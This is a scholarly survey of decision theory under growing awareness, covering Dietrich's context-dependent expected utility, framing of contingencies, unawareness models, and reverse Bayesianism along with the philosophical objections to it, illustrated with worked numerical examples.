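The sixth axiom is weaker than Savage's version, which requires the agent to have infinitely many states in mind. It requires only that she could bring the minor events to mind without disturbing her existing preferences. For example, three throws of a die would divide each of her states into 216 improbable parts. Her ranking of acts that depend only on such events must also be the same in every context. She can therefore consider only a handful of states at a time, although infinitely many detailed states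 must underlie them.

Dietrich also assumes that any set of outcomes the agent ever has in mind can occur in the same context as any set of states she ever has in mind. This assumption is stronger than it looks. When the conservationist realises that her moth might eat native plants, she gains a new outcome and a new state at once. The theory also requires a context in which she has the new outcome but only the old states, and completely ranks all the acts that combine them. Some of these acts will be as odd as Savage's hot-weather lemonade on a cold day.

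### The three rules

Dietrich proves that an agent satisfies the six axioms if and only if she maximises expected utility in every context and her utilities and probabilities obey three rules:

- The utilities of outcomes that two contexts share differ at most by a positive affine transformation.
- The probabilities of events that two contexts share differ at most by a common factor.
- Enough events keep the same probability in every context, however she describes them. "Enough" means that, for any positive number, one can divide the detailed states into events of this kind whose probabilities are all at or below that number.

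In each context, the agent's probabilities are unique, and her utilities are unique up to a positive affine transformation. If there is only one context, the first two rules have no effect and the result is Savage's theorem.

The first rule follows from the second axiom. In two contexts with the same states, the agent gives the same ranking to acts whose outcomes belong to both. Her two utility functions therefore represent the same ranking of these acts, so they differ on the shared outcomes only by a positive affine transformation.

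For the second rule, suppose the planner gives an earthquake a probability of 0.02, a fire 0.04 and normal operation 0.94. He then thinks of tsunamis and gives them 0.05. The rule requires him to multiply the old probabilities by 0.95, which yields 0.019, 0.038 and 0.893, so a fire remains twice as probable as an earthquake. (The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø call a closely related rule reverse Bayesianism.)

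Coin tosses illustrate the third rule. An agent may rarely think about ten heads in a row, but whenever she does, she gives it a probability of 1/1,024. Dietrich interprets events whose probability stays constant in this way as those the agent treats as objective risks.

Together the rules separate beliefs from values, since redescribing outcomes changes no probabilities and redescribing states changes no relative utilities. But the first rule constrains only the outcomes that remain after the change. If the cook splits "the dish" into a pleasant version and an inedible one, her other outcomes must keep their relative utilities, while the two new outcomes can have any utilities.

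### An interval whose utility changes

Dietrich illustrates the first rule with an agent who thinks about numbers in intervals. The detailed outcomes run from 0 up to 100, and the interval [50,100) includes 50 and everything above it except 100. She might value each interval by some fixed feature, such as the utility of its midpoint. An interval then has the same utility whichever other intervals she distinguishes.

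Alternatively, she might number her intervals from lowest to highest and use each interval's number as its utility. If she distinguishes only [0,50) and [50,100), the upper interval has utility 2. If she then splits the lower one into [0,10) and [10,50), the upper interval has utility 3, even though neither its content nor its description has changed.

This does not break the first rule, because the two partitions share only [50,100), and a positive affine transformation can turn any one number into any other, in this case by adding 1. If they shared two outcomes, she would only have to keep them in the same order. If they shared three, she would also have to preserve the ratio of the gaps between their utilities.

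Suppose she starts with four intervals, [0,25), [25,50), [50,75) and [75,100), and assigns them utilities 1 to 4 in order. She then splits [25,50) at 40 and assigns the resulting five intervals utilities 1 to 5. The three intervals she did not split had utilities 1, 3 and 4, and now have 1, 4 and 5. The utility of [50,75) was two thirds of the way from the lowest utility to the highest, and is now three quarters of the way.

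She might face a choice between [50,75) for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of [75,100) and a 30% chance of [0,25). Before the split she takes the gamble, because its expected utility is 3.1 and that of the certain option is 3. After the split she refuses it, because its expected utility is 3.8 and that of the certain option is 4. She had all three outcomes in mind throughout, so the reversal violates the second axiom. Dietrich notes that numbering intervals in this way always obeys the first rule if she never has more than three intervals in mind, or if she never has more than four and they always cover the whole range.

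### When a merged outcome is worth more than its parts

The theorem lets the agent rescale her utilities and probabilities between contexts. Dietrich also defines three stricter kinds of representation.

| Representation | Utilities | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| General | Shared outcomes keep their relative utilities | Shared events keep their relative probabilities |
| Unified | Each outcome has one utility in all contexts | Each event has one weight, which the agent rescales in each context so that the total is 1 |
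| Stable | Each outcome has one utility in all contexts | Each event has one probability in all contexts |
| Classical | An outcome's utility is the average utility of the detailed outcomes it covers | An event's probability depends only on the detailed states it covers |

The planner who newly considers tsunamis can have a unified representation but not a stable one, because giving the new possibility positive probability leaves less for the old ones. Stability is more plausible when the agent only describes the existing possibilities in more detail.

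Even a stable representation permits some strange valuations. Suppose the cook's outcomes always include a feast, worth 10, and going hungry, worth 0. When she thinks about salt, the pleasant dish is worth 6 and the inedible dish 1. When she doesn't think about salt, "the dish" is worth 8, more than either version. She obeys the first rule, because "the dish" and its two versions never appear in the same context. Dietrich calls this a dynamic dominance violation. His explanation is that an agent who has merged two outcomes no longer sees the cases the merged outcome covers, and so values it as indivisible.

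Redescribing an outcome can also change how probable an agent thinks it is. She may think it unlikely that country A will attack country B, and equally unlikely that B will attack A. But if she thinks of the outcome as "war", she may find it likely, because she has not noticed that a war requires one of the two attacks.

The cook's valuation can cost her money. Suppose she holds a ticket that gives her a 70% chance of the feast and otherwise leaves her hungry, so its expected utility is 7. While she thinks only of "the dish", she would pay a little to exchange the ticket for it. Once she thinks about salt, she would pay to get the ticket back, because either version of the dish is worth less than 7 to her. Anyone who knew she would think about salt could profit from both trades.

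A classical representation rules this out because, like Jeffrey's theory, it averages over the versions of "the dish", so the dish's utility cannot be above 6. Dietrich regards Bolker's theorem as a promising route to axioms for classical utilities, but does not supply any axioms. The outcomes from all the agent's contexts need not form the kind of algebra that the theorem requires.

He is also unsure that the classical agent makes sense. If she can value "the dish" by averaging over versions of it, it is odd that she does not have those versions in mind. Perhaps she can think of them but normally uses the coarse outcome for simplicity, and considers the details only when she assigns a utility. That would not explain how she accounts for a flavour she has never tasted and cannot imagine.

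London and Mohseni's condition on refinement is weaker, since it only rules out expecting a coarse option's value to change. They say it fits Steele and Stefánsson's principle that a rational agent should not expect her preference rankings to change as her awareness grows. The cook could meet both requirements and still value "the dish" at 8 on one occasion, because she may have had good reason to expect better versions than the ones she found.

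### Why one common scale may not exist

Dietrich points out that, even if the first rule allows only rescaling, with three contexts it can be impossible to rescale the agent's utilities so that every outcome has the same number in every context. After one rescales the utilities in the second context to match the first, and those in the third to match the second, the third may not match the first. The numbers in the following illustration are not his.

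| Context | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0 | – | – | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| Third | – | – | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A dash means the agent does not have the outcome in mind. In the first context, the utility gap between a and b is twice the gap between e and f. For example, she is indifferent between an act that yields a with probability 1/3 and f otherwise, and an act that yields b with probability 1/3 and e otherwise. In the second context, the gap between c and d is twice the gap between a and b. In the third, the gap between e and f is twice the gap between c and d.

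Any two of these contexts share exactly two outcomes and rank them the same way, so her utilities obey the first rule. But they cannot all be put on one scale. Doubling the utilities in the second context raises *a* to 2, matching the first context, and raises *c* to 4. Multiplying those in the third by four also raises *c* to 4, but it raises *e* to 8, and *e* is 1 in the first context. No other choice of scale works, because a single utility function would have to make the gap between *e* and *f* eight times as large as itself. That is possible only if the gap is zero, and she strictly prefers *e* to *f*.

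Each context therefore has a utility function, but no single function fits all three. The agent's preferences are complete and Archimedean in every context, but the assumption of a fixed domain fails, and adding utilities for new outcomes to the existing ones is not enough to fix this.

Dietrich shows that the problem disappears if all the contexts share two outcomes. The agent must also value these two differently, since two outcomes with equal utility do not fix a unit. The problem also cannot arise for an agent who could at some point have all six outcomes in mind. The first rule would then require her utilities in that larger context to agree with those in all three smaller ones, and no utilities could do so.

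Growing awareness alone cannot produce the inconsistency either. Suppose the agent only refines and expands her outcomes, one change after another. After each change, she can rescale her new utilities to match the old ones on the outcomes that survive. An outcome never comes back once she has split it, so any outcome she has in mind at two different times has been there throughout and has kept its number. The resulting scale will be consistent, though it may be partly a matter of convention, because a change that leaves only one old outcome does not fix the new unit. The cycle in the table arises only if the agent loses sight of e and f when she takes up c and d, which is more typical of someone moving between different presentations of a choice than of someone learning.

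### When only beliefs depend on the description

*Framing Contingencies* (Ahn and Ergin, 2010) lets the description of states affect beliefs while utilities stay fixed. An earlier version (2007) opens with two health insurance contracts. One sets a $500 deductible for surgery. The other sets a $500 deductible for laminotomies, a kind of spinal operation, and a $500 deductible for other surgeries. The coverage is the same, but a customer might pay more for the second because it mentions an operation she had overlooked.

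In their model, the agent attaches a weight ν(E) to each event E. If a description lists the events E₁, …, Eₙ, she gives each one the probability

P(Eᵢ) = ν(Eᵢ) / [ν(E₁) + … + ν(Eₙ)].

Suppose the customer gives surgery and prenatal care a weight of 1 each and no treatment a weight of 8. The probability of surgery is then 1/10. If the contract lists laminotomies and other surgeries separately, and she gives them weights of 0.5 and 1, the probability of surgery rises to 1.5/10.5, or 1/7. Prenatal care becomes less probable, but it is still one-eighth as probable as no treatment. If the weight of every event equalled the sum of the weights of its parts, the description would make no difference and she would be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

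The same formula captures a mistake by the mathematician Jean d'Alembert, who thought that two tosses of a fair coin had a 2/3 chance of producing at least one head. He listed three possibilities (heads on the first toss, heads only on the second, and no heads) and gave them equal weight. If he had split the first possibility according to the second toss, he would have reached the correct answer, 3/4.

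Experiments support the idea that descriptions affect beliefs. Ahn and Ergin cite a 2005 study in which Craig Fox and Robert Clemen asked business students at Duke University to estimate the probabilities of various salary ranges. The answers depended heavily on how finely the researchers divided the ranges for Harvard law graduates, but much less for graduates of the students' own programme. Descriptions can also affect beliefs when people already know all the possibilities. In another experiment, people's estimates of the chance that Sunday would be the hottest day of the week depended on whether they thought of the other days separately or together. The *Supplement to "Framing Contingencies"* by Ahn and Ergin (2010) mentions experiments in which listing an event's unlikely cases lowered its estimated probability instead of raising it.

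Probabilities can form the same kind of cycle as the utilities in the table. In an example from Ahn and Ergin, there are four states, numbered 1 to 4. When the agent's description groups them as {1,2} and {3,4}, she gives {1,2} a probability of 2/3. Under every other description, she gives all the listed events equal probability. She therefore treats {1,2} and {3} as equally likely under one description, {3} and {2} under another, and {2} and {3,4} under a third. No single set of weights fits all these judgments, because the chain implies that {1,2} and {3,4} have equal weight, but she considers {1,2} twice as probable when she compares them directly.

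Ahn and Ergin exclude these cycles with an axiom they call binary bet acyclicity. If the agent prefers a bet on one event to a bet on a second, the second to a third, and so on, she must not prefer the last bet to the first. The axiom applies only when each event in the chain is incompatible with the next, and the last with the first. They need it only when any description may follow any other. If descriptions become finer in one fixed order, a version of Savage's sure-thing principle is enough. The supplement shows that, under mild conditions, the axiom amounts to requiring that the relative weights of two events do not depend on the order in which the agent meets the descriptions. A parallel condition on ratios of utility gaps would exclude the cycle in the table, but Dietrich's axioms do not include one.

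Utilities stay fixed in this model because the prizes stay fixed. A $500 deductible is the same on both insurance contracts, so if the customer pays more for the one with the longer list, her beliefs must have changed. If a new description applies to the prize itself, as with the cook's dish, a change in what she will pay could reflect her beliefs about the versions or how she values them, and the model gives no way to tell which.

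### Whether only the modeller can see the detailed outcomes

The detailed outcomes in Dietrich's theory may be ones the agent has never conceived of, which raises the question of how they can affect what she should prefer.

For the most part they do not have to. The agent ranks only acts that she can describe, because Dietrich thinks that preferences should concern things the agent can conceive. The first rule applies to her own outcomes, whatever they contain, but it requires a way to tell when outcomes in different contexts are the same. The detailed outcomes provide this, since two outcomes are the same if they cover the same details. Without that test, someone has to judge whether "the dish" means today what it meant yesterday. The objection is much more serious for the classical representation, which needs a utility and a probability for the detailed outcomes.

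Describing options in full detail can also make a consistent agent look inconsistent. If an observer describes an agent's options this way and sees her choose one act over another in one context, then reverse her choice in a second, the observer will conclude that her preferences have changed. On Dietrich's account, she may have represented the same pair of acts in two different ways, and ranked each pair of representations consistently. The patients who judged surgery by survival figures or by mortality figures would fit this account. But it risks explaining too much, since one could attribute any reversal to a change in description. If no two contexts share an act as she represents it, the requirement that she rank shared acts the same way rules nothing out. Dietrich lists several kinds of evidence for what an agent has in mind, including what she reports and how others presented the choice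 to her. The theory is testable only to the extent that such evidence is independent of the choices the theory is meant to explain.

In *Do You Know What I Mean?*, Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin (2026) show that one need not assume the detailed level from the start. They begin with two languages, which may belong to two people or to one person at different times, and ask how well statements in one can be expressed in the other. In their example, one speaker describes oil prices in steps of $10 and the other in steps of 100 yuan, with 100 yuan equal to $15. "Between 500 and 700 yuan" means between $75 and $105, which the first speaker cannot express exactly. Her best approximation from inside is "between $80 and $100", the most general statement in her language that implies the original. Her best approximation from outside is "between $70 and $110", the most specific statement in her language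 that the original implies.

Such translations must meet three conditions. First, the inner translation in one direction must fit with the outer translation in the other, so that a yuan statement implies the inner translation of a dollar statement exactly when the yuan statement's outer translation implies the dollar statement. Second, a statement's inner translation must imply its outer translation. Third, translation must preserve negation as far as the speakers' awareness allows. If both languages are rich enough for best approximations to exist, translations that meet these conditions exist if and only if there is a single set of states in which the statements of both languages describe events. One can then construct this set from the translations.

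The method also detects possibilities that one speaker has overlooked. Suppose the second speaker knows that oil prices can be negative, as they briefly were early in the Covid pandemic, but the first has never considered it. The second speaker's "below 200 yuan" then has an inner translation, "below $30", but no outer one, because nothing in the first speaker's language is broad enough to include a negative price.

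This answers part of the objection, because the detailed states can come from comparing two descriptions instead of being something only the modeller knows. But someone who understands both languages still has to supply the translations. The cook can do this only after she thinks of salt, provided she remembers what she meant by "the dish".

Guerdjikova and colleagues note that an inexact translation gives a range of probabilities, with the inner translation as the lower limit and the outer translation as the upper one. They leave a full treatment of beliefs to later work and do not discuss utilities. The same limits would not work for desirability, because a broader description can be better or worse than a narrower one. Suppose the inner translation of an outcome is worth 0, the rest of the outcome is worth 10, and the extra cases the outer translation includes are worth −10, all with equal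 probability. By Jeffrey's averaging rule, the outcome is worth 5, while both of its translations are worth 0.

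## Learning of outcomes never conceived before

Dietrich connects an agent's old and new utilities through an underlying level of detailed outcomes. Karni and Vierø's *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010) does not use that level. Its agent constructs states from the acts and outcomes she knows about, and adds states when she discovers another act or outcome. She then has to decide how probable the new states are and how much she values any new outcomes. Savage's single set of states cannot describe her position, and inferring from her choices that she had overlooked something takes some care.

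### Why one set of states is too few

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) prove in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* that a standard model leaves no room for unawareness. They illustrate the difficulty with a Sherlock Holmes story. If a man breaks in at night, the dog barks. If a dog breaks in, the cat howls. One night both animals are silent, and Holmes infers that there was no intruder. Watson misses the significance of the silence and still thinks all three cases possible. He doesn't know whether a man broke in. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know, because he thinks it possible that a man broke in and that he learned of it from the barking. Watson therefore seems to be unaware of the possibility.

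But he is in this condition only on silent nights, so "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" and "there was no intruder" describe the same state. Watson never knows that there was no intruder. Because this is true in every state, he knows that he doesn't know it, which makes him aware of the event "there was no intruder". So in the model he is aware of being unaware of a human intruder, which is absurd.

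The earlier proof assumed that the agent knows whatever is true in every state. Dropping this assumption does not help much. Dekel and colleagues show that if the agent knows whatever follows from something she knows, then being unaware of a single event leaves her knowing nothing. If instead she knows only the obvious truths about things she is aware of, such as "if it rains, it rains", then being unaware of one event makes her unaware of every event.

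They trace the problem to the assumptions that every state is a real possibility, in which each statement is either true or false, and that whether the agent knows a statement depends only on the states in which it is true. They suggest adding states as the agent sees them, in which a statement the agent has never considered is neither true nor false. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) disputes the result. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that standard models can represent at least two of them.

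*Knowing that you do not know everything* (Rathke, 2026) proves that an agent whose knowledge is always true, and who knows what follows from it, cannot know whether there is anything left to learn. When she discovers a new event, she learns that her earlier knowledge was incomplete, but she cannot tell whether it is complete now, so she does not know when to stop looking.

### What choices reveal

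Under Schipper's criterion, an agent is unaware of an event when neither the event nor its negation affects her choices. *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2009) applies this criterion to the buyer of a firm that may face a lawsuit. Three contracts differ only in their small print. The buyer bears the cost of a lawsuit under the first contract, and the seller bears it under the second. Under the third, the seller bears the cost but receives extra money from the buyer if there is no lawsuit.

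| Contract | Value if there is a lawsuit | Value if there is none | Value to a buyer who has not thought of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Third | 100 | 80 | 100 |

A buyer certain there will be no lawsuit is indifferent between the first two contracts but prefers the second to the third, while a buyer certain there will be one prefers the second to the first. Whatever probability a buyer assigns to a lawsuit, she will not be indifferent between all three contracts, so a buyer who is indifferent between them has not thought of the lawsuit. In *Preference-Based Unawareness*, Schipper (2011) proves that this test agrees with a knowledge-based definition, under which an agent is unaware of an event if she doesn't know it and doesn't know that she doesn't know it.

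In Schipper's theory, such a buyer maximises expected utility using whichever of several sets of states matches her awareness. The test assumes that she chooses this way, so it cannot show that she does. Offering her the contracts may also change the awareness the test is meant to measure, because a careful reader will find the lawsuit in the small print. She might prefer the first act to a second and the second to a third, then notice something in the third and prefer it to the first. From this one cycle, an observer could infer that she had been unaware of something, but not what it was.

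### States built from acts and outcomes

Karni and Vierø take the agent's acts and outcomes as given and define a state as a function that assigns an outcome to every act. A state therefore specifies what would happen whichever act she chose. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø 2020), which generalises the theory, gives the example of an injured athlete who can take a painkiller or abstain. He thinks he will be fit to compete either next month or not until next year. Since each of the two acts could lead to either outcome, there are four states.

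| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the drug | Month | Month | Year | Year |
| Abstain | Month | Year | Month | Year |

The athlete is sure that he will not be fit next month without the drug, so he gives states 1 and 3 a probability of zero. Karni and Vierø call all four states conceivable but only states 2 and 4 feasible.

His model can grow in three ways, one of which is the discovery of a new outcome, such as never competing again. Each of his two acts then has three possible outcomes, so there are nine states, including the original four. Karni and Vierø compare this to Columbus, who could not have counted a new continent among the possible results of his voyage.

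He may instead discover a new act, such as physiotherapy. Each state must now also specify the result of physiotherapy, so the original four states each split in two, making eight. Their historical example is nuclear fission, a new way to produce two familiar outcomes, electricity and explosions.

Finally, he may discover a new link between an act and an outcome he already knew, for instance that he could recover in a month without the drug. The conceivable states stay the same, but one he had ruled out becomes feasible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, without realising that the water bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. Conditioning on evidence can't represent such a discovery, since it never raises a probability from zero.

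### Keeping old preferences

At each level of awareness, the agent has complete and Archimedean preferences over all assignments of lotteries to states, and she maximises expected utility. Two further axioms relate her preferences before and after she discovers an outcome.

The axiom of invariant risk preferences requires the agent to rank lotteries over the old outcomes as she did before. The traveller who was indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, must still be indifferent after she first hears of Dakar. Her new utility function can keep 0 for Amsterdam, 3/4 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff, and add a number for Dakar. Dietrich's first rule has the same effect.

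Awareness consistency requires that if two acts have the same results in every new state, the agent ranks them as she did before she knew of those states.

The first of these axioms is redundant, as Karni and colleagues note, citing a proof by Dominiak and Tserenjigmid. Suppose p and q are lotteries over old outcomes, and two acts have the same results in the new states, but one yields p in all the old feasible states and the other yields q there. By awareness consistency, the agent ranks these acts as she used to rank p and q. By the standard axiom that improving the prize on a feasible event improves the act, she also ranks them as she ranks p and q now, so her old and new rankings of p and q must agree. Anyone who thinks that awareness growth can reasonably change an agent's attitude to old lotteries must also reject awareness consistency or one of the standard axioms.

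### Reverse Bayesianism

The main result, called reverse Bayesianism, is that the agent's probabilities for the old states keep the same ratios to one another. This holds because her preferences between acts that differ only in the old states determined her old probabilities, and awareness consistency preserves those preferences.

Suppose the athlete gives probability 0.6 to state 2, in which the drug gets him fit next month, and 0.4 to state 4, in which it makes no difference. He then realises that the drug might end his career, and gives a probability of 0.1 to a new state in which it does so and abstaining would have had him fit next year. The old states now share 0.9 in the old proportions:

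0.9 · 0.6 = 0.54 and 0.9 · 0.4 = 0.36.

If he later rules out the new state, conditioning on that divides both probabilities by 0.9 and returns them to 0.6 and 0.4, so awareness growth reverses ordinary Bayesian learning.

Let being fit next month have utility 1 and being fit next year utility 0. Before the discovery, taking the drug had an expected utility of 0.6 and abstaining had 0, so he would have taken it. Afterwards, taking the drug has an expected utility of 0.54 + 0.1u, where u is the utility of never competing again. He should abstain if u is below −5.4. If he had given the new state a probability of 0.2, the threshold would have been −2.4.

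The theory determines neither the 0.1 nor u. Once the athlete has conceived of the end of his career, he can calibrate u with lotteries in the usual way. Valuing an outcome that he still cannot describe is a separate problem. Karni and Vierø deny that leaving the 0.1 undetermined is a serious limitation. Ordinary Bayesian theory does not determine an agent's initial probabilities either, and Savage derived them from the agent's preferences. Karni and Vierø would likewise derive the probability of the new state from the athlete's preferences after the discovery. This is a fair defence of the theory as a representation of preferences, but an athlete who is still making up his mind has no such preferences from which to derive the probability.

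### Pinning down the new probabilities

Even the probability of each new result may not determine the probabilities of the new states. Suppose the athlete discovers physiotherapy and gives it a 0.5 chance of getting him fit next month. States 2 and 4 each split in two, and their parts must still add up to 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. But physiotherapy might work mainly when the drug would also work, or mainly when it would not. The 0.5 could come entirely from the 0.6, or it could be 0.1 from the 0.6 plus all of the 0.4.

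Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2020), in *Operationalizing Reverse Bayesianism*, add an assumption they call act independence. The agent must still supply the probabilities of the new events, but the assumption then determines the rest of the revised distribution, whether the agent discovers an act, an outcome or a link. For example, if the results of the drug and of physiotherapy are probabilistically independent, the four parts must have probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. They apply the assumption to safety regulation.

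When discoveries come from repeated sampling, past experience can supply a number. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, studies an agent who draws objects one at a time and cannot name the kinds she has not yet seen. After T draws that have produced k different kinds, a well-known family of rules gives the next object a probability of

(α · k + θ) / (T + θ)

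of being a new kind. A kind that has appeared n times gets (n − α) / (T + θ). The parameter θ reflects how strongly she expects novelty at the outset, and α how much past novelty makes her expect more.

Augustus De Morgan's rule from 1838, perhaps the oldest of its kind, sets α to 0 and θ to 1. After six red balls and three blue ones, it gives red a probability of 6/10, blue 3/10 and a new colour 1/10. If the next ball is green, the probabilities become 6/11 for red, 3/11 for blue, 1/11 for green and 1/11 for yet another colour. Red remains twice as probable as blue, so the rule satisfies reverse Bayesianism, as does every rule in the family. Schipper derives such rules from an agent's preferences, so one can in principle measure θ and α from her choices. This works only if she regards the draws as alike, and an athlete with only one career has no series of similar events to count.

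### Discoveries that rule out old states

The original theory assumes that every state the agent thought feasible remains feasible after the discovery. Scientific discoveries often violate this assumption. The Michelson–Morley experiment, which found no difference in the speed of light in perpendicular directions, was strong evidence against states that physicists had previously taken seriously.

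Karni and colleagues therefore let a discovery remove old states. In their version of the example, the athlete learns that the drug is highly addictive. If he takes it, he will be in rehabilitation next month and may never compete again. State 2 is now impossible, which leaves state 4 and the new state in which the drug ends his career. Abstaining is clearly better because it gets him fit next year in both states.

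They weaken awareness consistency to allow for this. The agent must keep her old ranking of two acts only if the acts also agree in every state that the discovery eliminates. Probability ratios among the surviving old states then stay fixed. This does not constrain the athlete, because only one old state survives, so he may divide the probability between it and the new state however he likes.

One could also describe his change of mind in two steps. The new state appears first, and ordinary conditioning later rules out state 2. The final probabilities can be the same. But if he has to decide after the first step but before the second, he may still take the drug, because he gives some probability to being fit next month.

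The generalisation allows a discovery to reduce a state's probability to zero, but not to halve its probability relative to another surviving state. Karni and colleagues defend this difference by arguing that evidence can refute a hypothesis but can only support a true one. That seems too strict, because much evidence that refutes neither of two hypotheses still favours one over the other. The best-known objections to reverse Bayesianism concern discoveries that provide such evidence.

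### When new awareness bears on old possibilities

Karni and Vierø apply their rule to states, which exclude one another. Some philosophers, including Richard Bradley, apply it to propositions more generally. Bradley thinks an agent who discovers a new possibility should keep her relative preferences as well as her relative beliefs.

Steele and Stefánsson object that thinking of a new possibility can give an agent a reason to reconsider the old ones. The planner on the island, for example, gave an earthquake a probability of 0.02 and a fire 0.04. When he thinks of tsunamis, he may also realise that earthquakes often cause them. Suppose he gives tsunamis 0.05, of which 0.03 covers cases with an earthquake and none covers cases with a fire. An earthquake without a tsunami now has a probability of 0.019 and a fire 0.038, which preserves the old ratio of 1 to 2. But the total probability of an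 earthquake is now 0.049, higher than that of a fire. This change violates the rule for propositions but not the rule for states.

Their remedy restricts the rule to pairs of propositions for which the new awareness is evidentially irrelevant. Mahtani (2021) sets out the condition in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*. Either both old propositions are incompatible with the new possibilities, or supposing that one of the new possibilities obtains does not change the ratio between the old propositions. Neither holds for earthquakes and fires, so the planner may change their ratio.

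Mahtani offers two cases to show that no restriction of this sort can work. In the first, you are staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give the landlord and Bob each a probability of 0.5 of being the singer, so the probability that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If the probabilities of "Bob" and "a tenant" must keep the same ratio, they remain equal, and the other tenant has probability zero. The restricted rule avoids this by fixing only the ratio of the landlord to Bob, which allows, for instance, 0.4 for each and 0.2 for the other tenant.

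In the second case, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you think the tails side always shows a lion. You give heads and the lion a probability of 0.5 each. You then become aware that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. Heads and the lion are both incompatible with Stonehenge, so the restricted rule requires them to remain equally probable. If Stonehenge gets 0.02, each of them gets 0.49. But the coin is fair, so heads should stay at 0.5 and the lion should fall to 0.48.

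The two cases have the same formal structure but different correct answers. The coin is also a problem for Karni and Vierø's rule for states. If the outcomes of the toss are the pictures that may land face up, Stonehenge is a new outcome and the rule lowers the probability of heads to 0.49. If the outcomes are heads and tails, Stonehenge only divides one of them and the probability of heads stays at 0.5. The theory gives the right answer only if the agent already knows which description to use.

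Mahtani concludes that the right response depends on the agent's dispositions towards propositions she has not yet considered. An agent who knows that the coin is fair is presumably disposed to give heads a probability of 0.5, whatever turns out to be on the other side. The agent has no similar disposition about the landlord, whose chance of being the singer depends on how many people live in the flat.

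Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, adds a case without known chances. You have no information about Jan's politics, so you give probability 1/3 each to her being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. You then learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. You might now give each of the four positions 1/4, because you would have done so if you had known of them all from the start. This makes "liberal" twice as probable as "conservative", though the two were equally probable before.

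This reasoning resembles d'Alembert's when he gave equal weight to three results of tossing a coin that were not equally likely. One might reply that the two kinds of liberal are subdivisions and should share the original 1/3. Pettigrew answers that political categories have no natural hierarchy that reflects how common they are, since a movement has its own reasons to want to be recognized as a main category. But then the original thirds were no better justified than the quarters, and the example mainly shows that an agent who was never confident in her probabilities has little reason to preserve their ratios.

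### Replies and repairs

One reply is that "a tenant" and "Bob" expressed different propositions before and after the new thought, so reverse Bayesianism never applied to them. Mahtani warns against taking this too far, because if every growth in awareness changes all the agent's propositions, the rule applies to nothing. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) has the agent first revise her set of possibilities, which includes working out how the old ones relate to the new, and only then extend her probabilities. He takes Mahtani's cases to show that a theory of the first step has to come before any rule for the second.

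de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that orthodox Bayesian theory needs no new rule at all. She holds that awareness growth consists in becoming able to distinguish more finely, so that every case is a refinement.

Pettigrew instead asks whether any rule has a good justification. He takes six standard arguments for Bayesian conditioning, some based on practical benefits and others on the accuracy of beliefs, and adapts them to awareness growth. The original arguments all support the same rule for new evidence, but the adapted versions support three different rules for awareness growth. One places no constraint on the new probabilities, another places a modest constraint, and the third is implausibly strict. One difficulty appears in an argument by Peter Brown, which assumes that the agent can list in advance the propositions she might learn and plan a response to each.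 She cannot do this for a proposition she has not conceived of. Pettigrew concludes that rationality constrains responses to new awareness much less than responses to new evidence.

(He sets aside those who think that an agent's evidence alone determines what her probabilities should be. For them, her old probabilities have no authority. One version of this view tells her to spread her probabilities as evenly as the evidence allows, which in Jan's case gives quarters.)

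*Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025) keeps the rule but lets the agent doubt her initial probabilities. She assigns a second-order probability to each of several candidate probability functions and adopts the most probable candidate. For example, if she assigns 0.9 to a candidate that gives some event probability 1/2, and 0.1 to another that gives it 2/3, she begins with 1/2.

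When she becomes aware of something new, reverse Bayesianism allows many ways to extend each candidate. Suppose she considers ten equally probable extensions of the first candidate and only one of the second. Each extension of the first then has a second-order probability of 0.09, while the extension of the second has 0.1. She adopts the extension of the second because it is the most probable, and the event's probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3. She appears to an observer to have violated reverse Bayesianism, although she followed it for every candidate and for her second-order probabilities.

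This could explain why a new idea sometimes leads people to abandon a whole outlook. Schipper has in mind experiences and ideas that transform an agent's view of the world. But the jump occurs because the agent adopts a single candidate. If she averaged over all of them, the event would have a probability of about 0.517 before and after. The proposal also doesn't help with the fair coin, where the agent is right to be confident about heads.

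### Whether attitudes to old outcomes stay fixed

These disputes are about beliefs and don't challenge Karni and Vierø's utility function. Its stability depends on invariant risk preferences, an assumption Schipper thinks will hold only in rather special cases. His own theory lets the agent have a different utility function at each level of awareness. In one of his examples, someone prefers onions to any other food until she becomes aware that an eminent expert suspects them of causing a fatal disease.

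A defender of the axiom can say that "eating onions" was a coarse outcome, and that the agent has revised her view of what it covers rather than her attitude to a fixed outcome. This keeps the axiom true, but the axiom then no longer applies to eating onions. If many old outcomes change in this way, her old utilities provide little guidance after a discovery.

The experimental evidence is limited. According to Schipper, an experiment he and Ma published in 2017 could not reject the hypothesis that risk preferences stay the same when awareness changes. Participants discovered only additional outcomes in some lotteries, which gave them little reason to reconsider what the old prizes were worth. The athlete's discovery is different, because learning that the drug could end his career may well change how much he minds waiting a year. After that experiment, Becker and colleagues ran the first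 one on reverse Bayesianism itself.

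## Putting a value on an outcome that cannot yet be described

The injured athlete put a value on never competing again only after he had thought of it. Until then he acted as if his list of outcomes were complete. Every agent in Karni and Vierø's original theory does the same, however often discoveries have surprised her. Most people are more cautious. A patient considering a newly approved drug knows it may have effects nobody has heard of, and this may make her reluctant to take it, even though she cannot say what those effects would be. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) extends the theory to agents like her.

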